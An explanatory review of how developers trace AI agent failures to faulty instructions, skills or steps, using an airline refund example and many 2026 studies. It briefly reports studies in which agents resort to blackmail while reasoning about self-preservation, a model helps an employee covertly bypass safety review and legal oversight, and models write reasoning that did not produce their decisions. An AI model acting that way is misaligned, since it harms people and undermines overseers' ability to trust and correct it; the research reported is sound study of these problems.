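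The rule would probably blame the agent in the case where the airline's policy states the 24-hour limit clearly, because the agent had the correct fact and did not use it. The definition by smallest change would classify the same run as an absent constraint, because an instruction to check the date would have prevented the refund. The rule suits a system that revises skills without supervision and could otherwise fill them with warnings. Adding the instruction is a small burden for an airline that pays for every late refund and cannot retrain the model.

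*PIVOT* (2026), which traces wrong answers to the decision that caused them, found that agents more often ignored information than lacked it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition.

Running the same text on a different model doesn't establish whether the text or the original model caused the failure. If a stronger model refuses a late refund, it may have followed a rule that the weaker one ignored, or it may have guessed a requirement that the text omits.

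Ma and colleagues did not measure how often their model sorted failures correctly, but their small test suggests that the kind of fault affects how well an edit works. On a task where the agent did not know where to save a report or in what format, one round of revision raised the score from 28.3% to 100%. On a task that involved working out deadlines, which depends more on reasoning, the score rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

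### One gap, several symptoms

In *SkillForge*, another team at Alibaba (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares each reply of a technical support agent with a human expert's reply to the same customer. A language model checks every poor reply for problems with knowledge, tool use, clarification (asking too much, too little or the wrong thing) and style. A second stage then looks for the part of the skill that might explain the problems and labels the content there as missing, insufficient or incorrect.

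The knowledge category includes facts that are in the skill but missing from the reply. SkillForge treats this as a sign that the skill's knowledge is badly organised, whereas Ma and colleagues would blame the agent. The same run could therefore lead to an edit in only one of the two systems.

In a study of 108 poor replies about cloud storage, the software found style problems in all 108, clarification problems in 97, knowledge problems in 76 and tool problems in 59. That is about three categories per reply, and the problems in a reply often had a single cause. For example, a customer provided a signed link, a web address that gives temporary access to a private file, and asked whether it would work. The expert confirmed that it would, but the agent sent a long checklist and asked for error codes. The software rated this reply as a serious failure in all four categories, though one missing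 fact, that a valid signed link opens a private file, explains most of the failure. A developer who saw only the style problem might have added an instruction to be brief, which would have made the answer shorter but still wrong.

When categories tie for severity, SkillForge picks the main one by a fixed order: knowledge, tools, clarification, style. The signed link got its label from this order, and the label happens to fit the case. In another of the 108 cases, a customer asked about an unexpected bill. The skill lacked the rule that a prepaid package does not cover earlier use, and the agent had no tool for looking up the customer's account. Adding the rule would have fixed only part of the failure.

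Missing knowledge was also the hardest problem to repair fully. Failures of style, tool use and clarification kept falling over successive revisions, but knowledge failures stopped falling after the first round. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts' replies, which sometimes contradicted each other or left out their reasoning. The researchers had also chosen to keep rare, case-specific facts out of the skill.

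### Where prompts meet code

Some faults lie between the text and the program that uses it. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) collected 146 real defects from 105 applications and 16 agent systems and sorted them into four groups: prompts and context, the format of the model's inputs and outputs, connections to tools, and general configuration.

One agent ran a web search when users asked it "What can you do?" because the program had no prompt for describing its own abilities. The code that chooses between sub-agents seemed to be at fault, since it had picked the research agent, but the developers fixed the defect by adding the missing prompt. In another defect, the error message pointed to a call to the model, but the fault was in code that sent an unnecessary field when a tool had returned nothing.

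LIDL, the researchers' diagnostic software, gathers suspicious files and asks a language model whether correctly repairing each one would remove the defect. This resembles the definition by smallest change, except that nobody makes the change or runs the program. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the model, LIDL's first three suggestions included a correct file for 76.7% of the defects and a correct line for 50.0%. For defects in prompts and context, they included a correct line in 64.8% of cases.

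For these figures, Tan and colleagues counted a location as correct if an accepted repair had changed it. But several repairs may work, as the refund example shows, so the location that was changed may not be the only possible fault. The figures are also weak evidence about a library of policies and procedures, because only 13 of the 146 repairs involved files other than code, such as configuration files and prompt templates. A correct location was not always enough for a repair. Given the files that LIDL suggested, a language model repaired 17 of the 146 defects.

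### Skills that cause failures

A failed run in which the agent used a skill does not show that the skill was harmful, because the agent might have failed without it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared pairs of runs that had the same task, model, harness, starting files and automatic check, and differed only in the skills available to the agent. One run used the skill being tested. The other, the reference run, used no skill or a different skill on the same subject.

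They counted a functional failure when the run with the skill failed and the reference run passed. If both passed, they looked for an efficiency regression, meaning a large increase in cost. Writing r_tok for the ratio of tokens used, skill run to reference run, and r_time for the ratio of running times, they required

min(r_tok, r_time) > 1  and  max(r_tok, r_time) > 2

The skill had to increase both token use and run time, and at least one of them had to more than double.

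The tasks came from two existing tests, one with 84 tasks in 11 fields and one with 490 programming tasks. To the skills supplied with these tests, the researchers added up to five similar ones per task from public websites, which made 20,664 pairs possible. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The runs they carried out gave 665 candidate cases. After removing duplicates and cases with weak evidence or doubtful checks, they had 307, made up of 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions. Because they searched for harm, these numbers do not show how often skills are harmful. They then read the evidence for each case and assigned one cause:

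| Effect | Cause | Cases | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional failure | Task implementation | 86 | The agent did a required part of the task wrongly (46), left it out (36) or got stuck in procedure (4) |
| Functional failure | Misplaced output | 24 | The agent put its work in the wrong location |
| Functional failure | Environment mismatch | 13 | The agent relied on software that failed, or tested its work under different conditions from the official check |
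| Functional failure | Applicability mismatch | 2 | The skill's description gave a misleading idea of when to use it |
| Efficiency regression | Excessive procedure | 114 | The agent did too much testing (67), used heavy methods (30) or explored too widely (17) |
| Efficiency regression | Context bloat | 46 | The skill's text made each call to the model more expensive |
| Efficiency regression | Dependency resolution | 22 | The agent had to install or repair additional software |

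Most of the harmful skills were on the right subject. In one task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. It left out the multiplication by 100 when it had the skill, but not in the reference run. In another task, the agent had to build a program with adjustable settings, including those of the program's language model. The skill's example showed how to adjust several settings but not the model's, and the agent copied the example, leaving out the model's settings.

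A developer could add the missing setting, which treats the fault in that example as missing knowledge, or add a rule that the task's requirements take priority over the skill's examples, which treats it as an absent constraint. The 86 cases of faulty task implementation describe errors in the agent's work, so a developer still has to decide what to change in the skill. Dong, Gao and colleagues favour the more general repair and advise skill authors to separate mandatory requirements from examples, defaults and optional steps.

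The efficiency regressions show the risk of repairs that add checks. An instruction to compare two dates adds almost no work for the airline's agent. But if the developers respond to every failure with another mandatory check, the agent will carry out all of them even on simple requests. Excessive testing and checking alone caused 67 of the 182 regressions.

Paired runs are much better evidence than a single failed run, but they have two weaknesses. Each pass or fail comes from one run, so some pairs may differ by chance, and the researchers relied on their reading of the trajectories to rule this out. Only 38 of the 125 functional failures are compared with a successful run that used no skill. The other 87 are compared with a run in which the agent passed using a different skill. That skill may have provided help that the examined skill lacked, and failing to help is a weaker kind of harm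 than spoiling a task the agent could have done alone.

*Learning by Doing* used repeated runs and newer models. It counted a task as lost if the agent passed at most one of three attempts with skills and at least two of three without them. On a set of business tasks, each combination of model and settings lost between 14 and 32 tasks and gained between 73 and 94. In three to nine of the losses, the agent had read a skill drawn from another agent's successful run on the same task.

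### Automatic diagnosis

Dong, Gao and colleagues also built SkillTriage, a program that assigns causes to confirmed cases. It receives the skill, both runs of a pair and the result of the check, and looks for differences that bear on each possible cause. For misplaced output, for instance, it compares where the task required files with where the agent wrote them. GPT-5.5 then chooses a cause from the researchers' list and cites the evidence. The program does this three times and takes the majority answer.

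SkillTriage chose the same detailed cause as the researchers in 111 of the 125 functional failures (88.8%) and 132 of the 182 efficiency regressions (72.5%). When it was wrong, it usually chose a closely related cause. For example, it might attribute a failure to an error in the agent's code when a helper function needed nearby was missing. The researchers had drawn up the list of causes from these same cases, so the program may do worse on others. It also had help that the airline's developers lack, because someone had already established that the skill was at fault and supplied a successful run for comparison.

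Diagnosis from a failed run alone is much less consistent. *Trace2Skill* (2026) compared two automatic analysts on 33 failures. One could open the agent's files, compare its answer with the correct one and try repairs, while the other had only the log. They agreed strongly on 4 failures and clearly disagreed on 18, either about the root cause or how to change the skill. Where the log contained messages about unreadable input, the log-only analyst named them as the main cause 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the other. The log-only analyst also gave three causes of failure for a run in which the agent's output was correct.

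## Why a failed run does not show which passage is at fault

Two analysts who read the same failed run can name different causes, as they did for many of the failures in *Trace2Skill*. More careful reading would settle some of these disagreements. But a run of an agent leaves less evidence about its instructions than a run of a program leaves about its code. The argument for this rests on five premises:

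1. Software can record which lines of a program ran. An agent's harness can record only which documents entered the prompt.
2. A programmer can usually repeat a failed run exactly. The same prompt can lead to a different run each time.
3. The programming language fixes what a line of code does. The effect of a passage depends on the other passages and on the model.
4. A programmer can compare code with a separate description of what it should do. A prompt is often both the description and the thing that runs.
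5. A program's log records what the program did. A model's account of its own reasons may be false.

If all five premises hold, a developer cannot deduce from one failed run which passage in the agent's documents caused the failure. But some of the premises are weaker than others, and ordinary software doesn't always have the advantages described in them.

### Which lines ran and which sentences mattered

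Programmers call the record of which lines each test runs coverage, and several formulas turn it into a ranking of suspects. A widely used one is the Ochiai score. For any unit of a program, such as a line,

score = failing runs that include the unit / √(all failing runs × all runs that include the unit)

The score is high for a unit that appears in most of the failures and few of the successes. Ge and colleagues explain why both conditions are needed. Counting only failures favours routine steps that occur in nearly every run. Using only the share of a unit's runs that failed favours rare units, because a unit that appeared once, in a failed run, gets a perfect score.

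Suppose the airline tests a conventional refund program and its agent on twelve requests each, and both get six right and six wrong.

| Unit | Failing runs that include it | Passing runs that include it | Ochiai score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A line that runs mainly for changed bookings | 6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| A line that looks up the booking | 6 | 6 | 0.71 |
| A line that ran once, in a failure | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
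| Any sentence in a refund policy that the agent always loads | 6 | 6 | 0.71 |

The programmer would start with the line for changed bookings. The agent's developers can't narrow their search this way, because every sentence of an always-loaded document scores 0.71, including the one about "recent bookings" and the one that gives the airline's postal address. Ge and colleagues write that an agent loads a skill document as a whole and interprets each instruction for itself, so nobody can observe which contents a run used. Their method therefore scores the agent's actions instead of sentences.

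The tie holds only within a document, because agents open many files on demand and the harness records each one. If the agent opened the service guide in five of the failures and one of the successes, the guide would score 5/√(6 × 6), or 0.83. The developers would have good reason to read it, but they could still be misled. Perhaps the agent opens the guide when a customer is upset, and customers who have missed the deadline are upset more often. Splitting the library into many short files would give a finer ranking, but it would also give the agent more chances to miss the right file.

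Coverage has a blind spot in software too, which is code that somebody forgot to write. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, give the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m and return the result in binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version, with the variable renamed, looks like this:

```python
1  def rounded_avg(n, m):
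2      total = 0
3      for i in range(n, m + 1):
4          total += i
5      return bin(round(total / (m - n + 1)))
```

The function gives the right answer for 1 and 5 and for 7 and 13, but for 7 and 5 it returns a binary zero instead of −1. Lines 2, 3 and 5 run in all three tests, so each scores 1/√(1 × 3), or 0.58. Line 4 does not run in the failing test and scores zero. The ranking cannot locate the fault because the fault is a missing check, which has no line to score. Missing knowledge and absent constraints in an agent's instructions are faults of the same kind, so the agent's developers are hardly worse off than programmers when looking for them. The difference is much larger when the fault is a sentence that is present but unclear.

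Tambon and colleagues have tried to develop a kind of test coverage for prose, but only for code-generation prompts. They split the prompt into separate requirements and use entropy, calculated from the probabilities a model assigns, to measure how unexpected a proposed test is to the model. Then they artificially increase the model's attention to one requirement. If the entropy falls by more than a set margin, the test counts as covering that requirement. Tests written to fill the gaps in this coverage revealed 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of programming problems, while tests guided by ordinary code coverage revealed 18% and 24%.

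This method links requirements to tests, so it might usefully show the airline that none of its test cases covers the 24-hour limit. It does not show whether the agent relied on that limit when it paid the refund on 12 March.

### Repeating a run

Ordinary software does not always give the same result twice either. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose a test of the refund function uses the real clock and a ticket bought at noon yesterday, and expects the function to allow the refund. The test passes in the morning and fails in the afternoon. Once the programmer replaces the real clock with a fixed time, the test gives the same result in every run.

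*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin et al., 2025) compares flaky tests with the varying output of language models. Programmers can often find and remove the cause of a flaky test, such as a dependence on the order in which tests run. Variation in a model's output is harder to diagnose because nobody understands the model's behaviour well enough.

When an agent's developers cannot repeat a run, they cannot do what a programmer does with a repeated run, which is to pause it at any line and inspect the values there. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers have no such control over a language model and can influence it only indirectly, by changing the prompt and watching what happens.

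People debugging an agent also can't find the cause of a failure by simply comparing a failed run with a successful one. If an ordinary program passes one test and fails another, something in the inputs must account for the difference. When an airline's agent pays one customer and refuses another who made the same request, no sentence in the policy explains the difference, because the agent had the whole policy both times. A sentence can only explain how often the agent pays, for example why it does so in, say, 30% of such runs instead of 2%.

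Repeated runs make up for much of this. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies and investigates it by editing the prompt. For the paper's evaluation data, CHIVE sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about one or two dollars. Most of the prompts came from ordinary chats, and a long agent run costs more to repeat. Still, randomness mainly makes the search more expensive, since the developers may need dozens of runs where the programmer needed one.

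### Passages that change each other's effect

Lines of code also affect each other. A function that returns an age in days will cause failures in another that expects hours. But the programming language defines what each line does, and the programmer can follow the number from one function to the next.

A harmless-looking sentence in a prompt can affect behavior that seems to have little to do with it. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The prompt had told it to respond with "NO other text", and when CHIVE removed this rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A person checking either prompt for errors would have had little reason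 to suspect these lines. The researchers picked the cases by hand, so they do not show how common such effects are.

New passages can also weaken old ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2024, and several said that adding requirements had made the model disregard earlier instructions. One said that two changes that worked well separately could produce a terrible result together. Another had to rewrite many prompts after a minor model update. Models have improved since then, and the researchers expected prompts to become less fragile.

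At the airline, the phrase "recent bookings" might cause few problems until the customer service team adds a sentence about giving customers the benefit of the doubt, and the agent starts paying late refunds. If rewording either sentence would stop the late refunds, the developers could correctly identify either one as the faulty passage.

How far a passage's effect depends on its exact wording is less clear, because recent studies disagree:

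- *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents in simulated public services and gave them prompts that left them free to decide what to do. In the education scenario, 60% of the runs with a Qwen model stated that the agent needed an instruction. With one rewording of the same meaning the share was 0%, and with another it was 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap between none and all.
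- *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used models to imitate the participants in behavioural studies. Three wordings of the same information produced scores that differed by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Changing the design of the agent made a larger difference in every case, from 3.2 to 24.4 points.
- *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the rules for using tools in the system prompt of a forecasting agent. Accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points, up in two fields and down in the third.
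- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded decision problems and found no statistically reliable change in what they chose to protect first. A second check had removed every rewording that altered the meaning or the constraints.

Wording made the most difference where the prompt left the agent to decide what its task was, and the least where the prompt set a definite task or offered fixed options. This pattern comes from only four studies, which used different models and measures, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, rewording a clear limit of 24 hours should change an agent's behavior less than rewording a phrase like "recent bookings". A misreading may also cause more problems for an agent than for a chatbot. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an agent can carry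 a misreading through its later actions, while most research on wording has used tasks with a single reply.

The faulty passage is hard to find partly because models are sensitive to wording, but more because each passage's effect depends on the others. Better models may be less sensitive to synonyms, but they will still read the refund policy in light of the service guide. Developers want this, because an agent that read each sentence in isolation could not apply an exception to a rule.

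### The prompt as its own specification

A specification describes what a program should do. The programmer could find the fault in line 3 of the refund function by comparing it with the airline's rule. The missing check in the averaging function is just as easy to find for anyone who has read that the function should return −1.

There may be no separate specification to check the agent's refund policy against. "The airline refunds recent bookings in full" is the text the agent acts on, and it may also be the only written statement of what the airline wants. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe prompts in general this way, as both specification and implementation. Chen and colleagues add that natural language has no universal standard of correctness. A syntax error stops a program from running, but a slip in a prompt may have no effect or may subtly change the meaning.

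Sometimes a requirement did not exist until something went wrong. One developer in the 2024 interviews estimated that about 80% of the requirements came from observing what the model did. Others added requirements when they found the model could do more than they expected. It is then hard to say that the old text was wrong, because nobody had yet decided what the model should do.

But the airline has other evidence of what it intended. It can ask the legal department what "recent" was supposed to mean, and it may have published conditions for its tickets. The test cases its developers wrote after the late refund are also a small specification. This premise is the easiest of the five to weaken because a team can write down what it wants separately from the text it gives the agent. Many ordinary programs also lack a complete specification.

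However, a separate specification is not enough to locate the fault. The test case for 12 March shows that the agent should have refused the refund, but not whether the policy, the refund skill or the model was at fault, because it describes only the outcome of the whole system and not what each passage should contribute.

### The agent's own explanation

An obvious shortcut is to ask the agent why it acted as it did. It might reply that it paid the refund because the policy allows refunds on recent bookings, which would point to a specific sentence. Some of the developers interviewed in 2024 asked models to explain themselves and felt that it helped.

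A program writes a log entry only when it reaches the instruction that the programmer put in the code for that purpose. A model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may describe the cause of the decision or just be a plausible story about it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give different explanations in different runs on identical input.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can also mislead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated workplaces in which an agent sometimes resorts to blackmail. The agent's reasoning may mention its own survival, which looks like the motive. The researchers removed such sentences and had the model continue from that point many times. Because a model often repeats a deleted thought in other words, they also measured what happened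 when the idea never reappeared. The sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the agent blackmailed anyone. The researchers also found that hints the reasoning never mentioned still influenced the answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The researchers could predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then altered those numbers to push the model towards a wrong answer. Sometimes the model invented facts to support the wrong answer, and sometimes its conclusion did not follow from its reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasoning that did not produce its decision, although nobody manipulates the airline's agent in this way.

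A model might still predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier tests on narrower tasks had given mixed results, and larger models may differ. In a related experiment, a much larger model trained on its own behaviour came close to, but did not clearly beat, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

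*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. The researchers asked one model to predict how another would answer, first without and then with the other's explanation of a similar answer. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten older models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it. The larger models succeeded much more often than the smaller ones, but the researchers still advise testing such explanations rather than assuming they are reliable.

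An explanation is therefore useful as a lead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple way to check one. In its example, a model judges Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains its verdict by saying that this was generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation of the new verdict should mention the secrecy. Similarly, if the airline's agent blames the phrase "recent bookings", the developers can replace it with the 24-hour limit and see whether the late refunds stop.

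Automatic tools need the same caution. *TRACE* (2026) describes software that traces an agent's failures to the documents and other material in its context. The software works backwards from the final reply and relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning, because that reasoning cites sources such as procedures. If the agent cites the refund policy but pays a refund because of a habit from its training, such software will probably attribute the failure to the policy.

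### Expert systems

Business knowledge can be easier to debug than this. Before language models, developers built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a large set of formal rules about a subject such as medicine. The textbook section *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes how to find a false rule by asking someone who knows the subject only yes-or-no questions.

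The airline's refund rules could look like this, where the arrow means "if":

```
R1  pay_refund ← ticket_qualifies and customer_agreed
R2  ticket_qualifies ← within_refund_limit
R3  within_refund_limit ← under_24_days_old
```

The system concludes that it should pay for the nine-day-old ticket, and an employee from the legal department says that this is wrong. The search then runs as follows:

1. The system used R1 to reach its conclusion. Asked about its two conditions, the employee answers that the customer did agree but that the ticket does not qualify.
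2. The system had used R2 to conclude that the ticket qualifies. The employee answers that the ticket is not within the refund limit.
3. The system had used R3 to conclude that it was. The employee answers that the ticket is indeed less than 24 days old.
4. The condition of R3 is true and its conclusion is false, so R3 is the faulty rule.

The employee needs to know the airline's rules but not how the system works. The method always succeeds because a system that reasons correctly can reach a false conclusion only by using a false rule, and it records every rule it uses.

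The textbook has a second procedure for missing rules. It starts from a conclusion that the system should have reached but did not, such as a refund for a ticket bought this morning. The expert looks for a rule that would give this conclusion and whose conditions are all true, picks a condition that the system could not prove, and repeats the search for that condition. If no suitable rule exists for a condition, the expert has found the gap. Coverage cannot find omitted code in this way. The procedure works because the expert knows what is true and can follow the failed proof to the point where the system has no rule for it.

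An agent's trajectory goes from "read the refund policy" to "promised a refund" with no record of the inferences in between. This adds to the trouble of working with a library that contains policies and procedures, parts of it written by lawyers and salespeople. Expert systems recorded each inference, and each rule had a fixed meaning that an expert could judge true or false without considering the others. However, somebody must turn every condition and exception into a formal rule for an expert system, while an agent can read the policy as the legal department wrote it.

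A team can recover part of the record by having the agent write down the purchase time, the current time, the difference and the limit before it pays, so that a person can check each item separately. The model may not have based its decision on these written steps, for the reasons given above. But if the payment tool requires these four values and calculates the result itself, ordinary code handles that part of the decision again.

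### Stronger models as readers

Modern models may be able to find a fault by reading alone, without coverage or repeated runs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) created 610 faulty versions of short programs, each with a fault in one line. They gave agents each program and a description of the problem it should solve. Without running anything, agents built on three recent models named the right line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. When the researchers made the programs more confusing to read without changing what they did, the agents still found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults.

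A strong model could presumably spot many faults in prose too, such as a refund policy without a time limit, but the conditions of this experiment were unusually favorable. The programs were typically about a dozen lines long and came with precise descriptions. The agents knew that each program had exactly one fault, and the researchers could prove which line it was on by restoring the original code. The airline has four documents, no complete specification and no guarantee that the text contains a fault.

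The rewriting that hurt the agents most included correct but awkward conditions with double negations. In about 70% of the new errors that two of the models made on these programs, the model blamed such a condition. A model that reviews a policy could likewise blame a clumsy sentence that does no harm. Telling the agents to run the program and check their suspicions removed more than 60% of those two models' remaining errors on the rewritten programs, so testing helped even where reading already worked well.

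Stronger models do not remove the need for clear text either. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that later ones depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react to phrasing, the requested format and the available tools.

### Linking a reply to its sources

A different line of research tries to supply the missing record by working out which parts of the context influenced a reply. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several approaches, including removing passages, using gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input) and estimating the effects with cheaper models. The basic idea of the removal methods is the leave-one-out score, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines for each passage as

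score = log p(reply | all passages) − log p(reply | all passages except this one)

Here p is the probability that the model gives exactly this reply. Suppose p falls from 0.60 to 0.15 when a developer removes the sentence about recent bookings. With natural logarithms, that sentence scores log(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39. A sentence whose removal does not change p scores zero.

This is evidence about influence, and it distinguishes between the sentences of a document. But if the refund policy and the service guide both encourage late refunds, removing either one may leave the probability almost unchanged, and both will then score close to zero. The model may also know something from training that makes the passage redundant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends the score to separate the influence of the passages from that of the model's existing knowledge.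 It divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores, and credits a passage if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If any score is positive, at least one passage will reach that share, so the rule will credit a passage even when all of them had very little influence.

Other methods avoid extra calls to the model. *LMLineage* (2026), from Lenovo, links every sentence an agent writes to similar passages in its input, in about one second per turn. These links help show where a statement came from, but similarity is weaker evidence of what caused a decision. For example, "Your ticket qualifies for a full refund" resembles the refund policy whether the policy was misleading or the agent misapplied it.

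Which passage is at fault also depends on what the developer wants to know. In a call to the refund tool, the booking number came from the lookup, but the decision to pay may have come from the policy. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that naming one main source for the whole action confuses the question of where its details came from with the question of why the agent took it. The paper's method takes the auditor's question as an input.

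Looking inside the model has not solved the problem so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions or lists of concepts, and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly said so in only 0.6% of cases. The tools were only allowed to read the activations, and methods that change them might perform better.

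All these methods assign influence to text the agent had. They can help show which of several suspect sentences is more likely to be at fault, but if the 24-hour limit is not in the library, there is no passage to identify.

### What developers ask and what tools answer

The developers Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had already run into these problems. One, with a background in software engineering, missed being able to set breakpoints, the places where a debugger pauses a program. Six described trying changes more or less at random until something worked. Eight said that their changes did not always fix the error, and three said that a change could introduce new errors. Even people who had written dozens of prompts did not trust their predictions of what a model would do. The interviews predate current models.

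A later study by Liang, Yang and colleagues shows which of the difficulties remained. They drew up a list of 50 questions that developers ask when they change a prompt. They started with unused parts of 16 of the 2024 interviews, extended the list in 2025 by watching eight developers at work, and then had 50 developers rate the questions. They also checked which questions 72 research and commercial tools could help to answer, most recently in October 2026.

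| Question | Developers who rated it a frequent need | Developers who would find a tool helpful | Tools that address it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What part of the prompt might cause the behaviour? | 88% | 85% | 2 |
| What part of a change might cause the behaviour in one version? | 67% | about 90% | None |
| What part of a change might cause the difference between two versions? | 83% | 86% | None |
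| What other parts of the prompt relate to this one? | 92% | 80% | None |
| What reason does the model give for its behaviour? | 29% | 73% | 4 |

The 88% is a share of the developers who rated the question, not of all 50. Developers rated a question only if they had already called the wider task frequent or helpful, and 63% had said that debugging by reading the prompt was a frequent task. Only about 5% of the people invited by email completed the survey. The count of tools is also generous, because it includes any tool with a relevant feature, whether or not the feature worked well. In practice, developers answered most of the questions by hand.

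Of the 72 tools, 28 could suggest or make changes to a prompt, but only two helped developers find the part responsible for a behaviour. A rewrite may well fix the failure, but like the airline's combined repair, it leaves developers unsure which part of the old prompt was wrong. The researchers covered only academic tools up to May 2025, so the count excludes newer systems such as the one by Ge and colleagues, which looks for the passage to edit before writing a revision.

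## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A trajectory records every step an agent took, but not which sentences it relied on. Many researchers therefore try to identify the step at which a failed run went wrong, which is known as step attribution. Most of this work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task and one of them, the orchestrator, often plans the work and assigns it to the others. Researchers can also use these methods on a single agent like the airline's.

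### The decisive step and the origin

Suppose the airline's refund policy says "The airline refunds recent bookings in full", the agent keeps working notes, and the late refund of 12 March happens like this:

| Step | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the refund skill and the refund policy |
| 2 | Looks up the wrong booking |
| 3 | Notices that the name does not match and looks up the right booking, bought on 3 March |
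| 4 | Writes in its notes that the ticket is a recent booking |
| 5 | Reaches the skill's instruction to check that the ticket qualifies, reads its own note and marks the check as passed |
| 6 | Tells the customer that the ticket qualifies, and the customer agrees |
| 7 | Calls the payment tool |

The origin of a failure is the earliest deviation that causes harm. Step 2 is a mistake, but the agent corrects it immediately, so the origin is step 4.

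The decisive step is the one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same trajectory with the mistake at step t corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. The decisive step is then

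t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Correcting step 4, 5, 6 or 7 would prevent the refund. The rule selects the earliest of these, so the decisive step is step 4, which is also the origin. This assumes that harmless mistakes, such as the one at step 2, don't count. Taken literally, the rule would select step 2, because the run would also succeed if step 2 were corrected and every later step were adjusted to be correct. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the first failure from which the agent does not recover.

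*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later step is supposed to catch an error, the run can still recover until that step. By this rule the decisive step is step 5, where the agent passes the check without comparing any dates, although the error originates in step 4. Defining "recent" could fix step 4, and ordering the agent to compare the dates could fix step 5.

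The origin and the decisive step often differ in real runs too. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read failed runs and mark the origin of each failure. People had already labelled a decisive step in 88 of these runs, and it matched the origin in 40. In 37, the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In the remaining 11, the origin came later, mostly because people had labelled an error that the agents later repaired. The researchers checked those 11 by hand, but they did not measure how well Claude's annotations agree with those of human readers.

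### Reading the log

The human labels come from Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations. In 126 of them, software assembled a team of agents for each question. These "generated" runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that Microsoft designed by hand, and average about 52 steps.

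Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive step:

- Whole log: the model reads everything and names a step.
- Step by step: the model sees the log one step at a time, says whether the newest step is a mistake, and stops at the first yes.
- Halving: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

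Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the log step by step might stop at the airline agent's harmless mistake in step 2. Halving needs only seven questions for a log of 128 steps, but one wrong answer early on permanently rules out the right step.

In 2025, reading step by step was the most accurate method with GPT-4o, but it found the labelled step in only 14.2% of cases on average, and in at most 8.8% of the hand-crafted runs. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent about half the time. But on the generated runs it found the right step less often than random guessing, which succeeds 19% of the time because those logs are short. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

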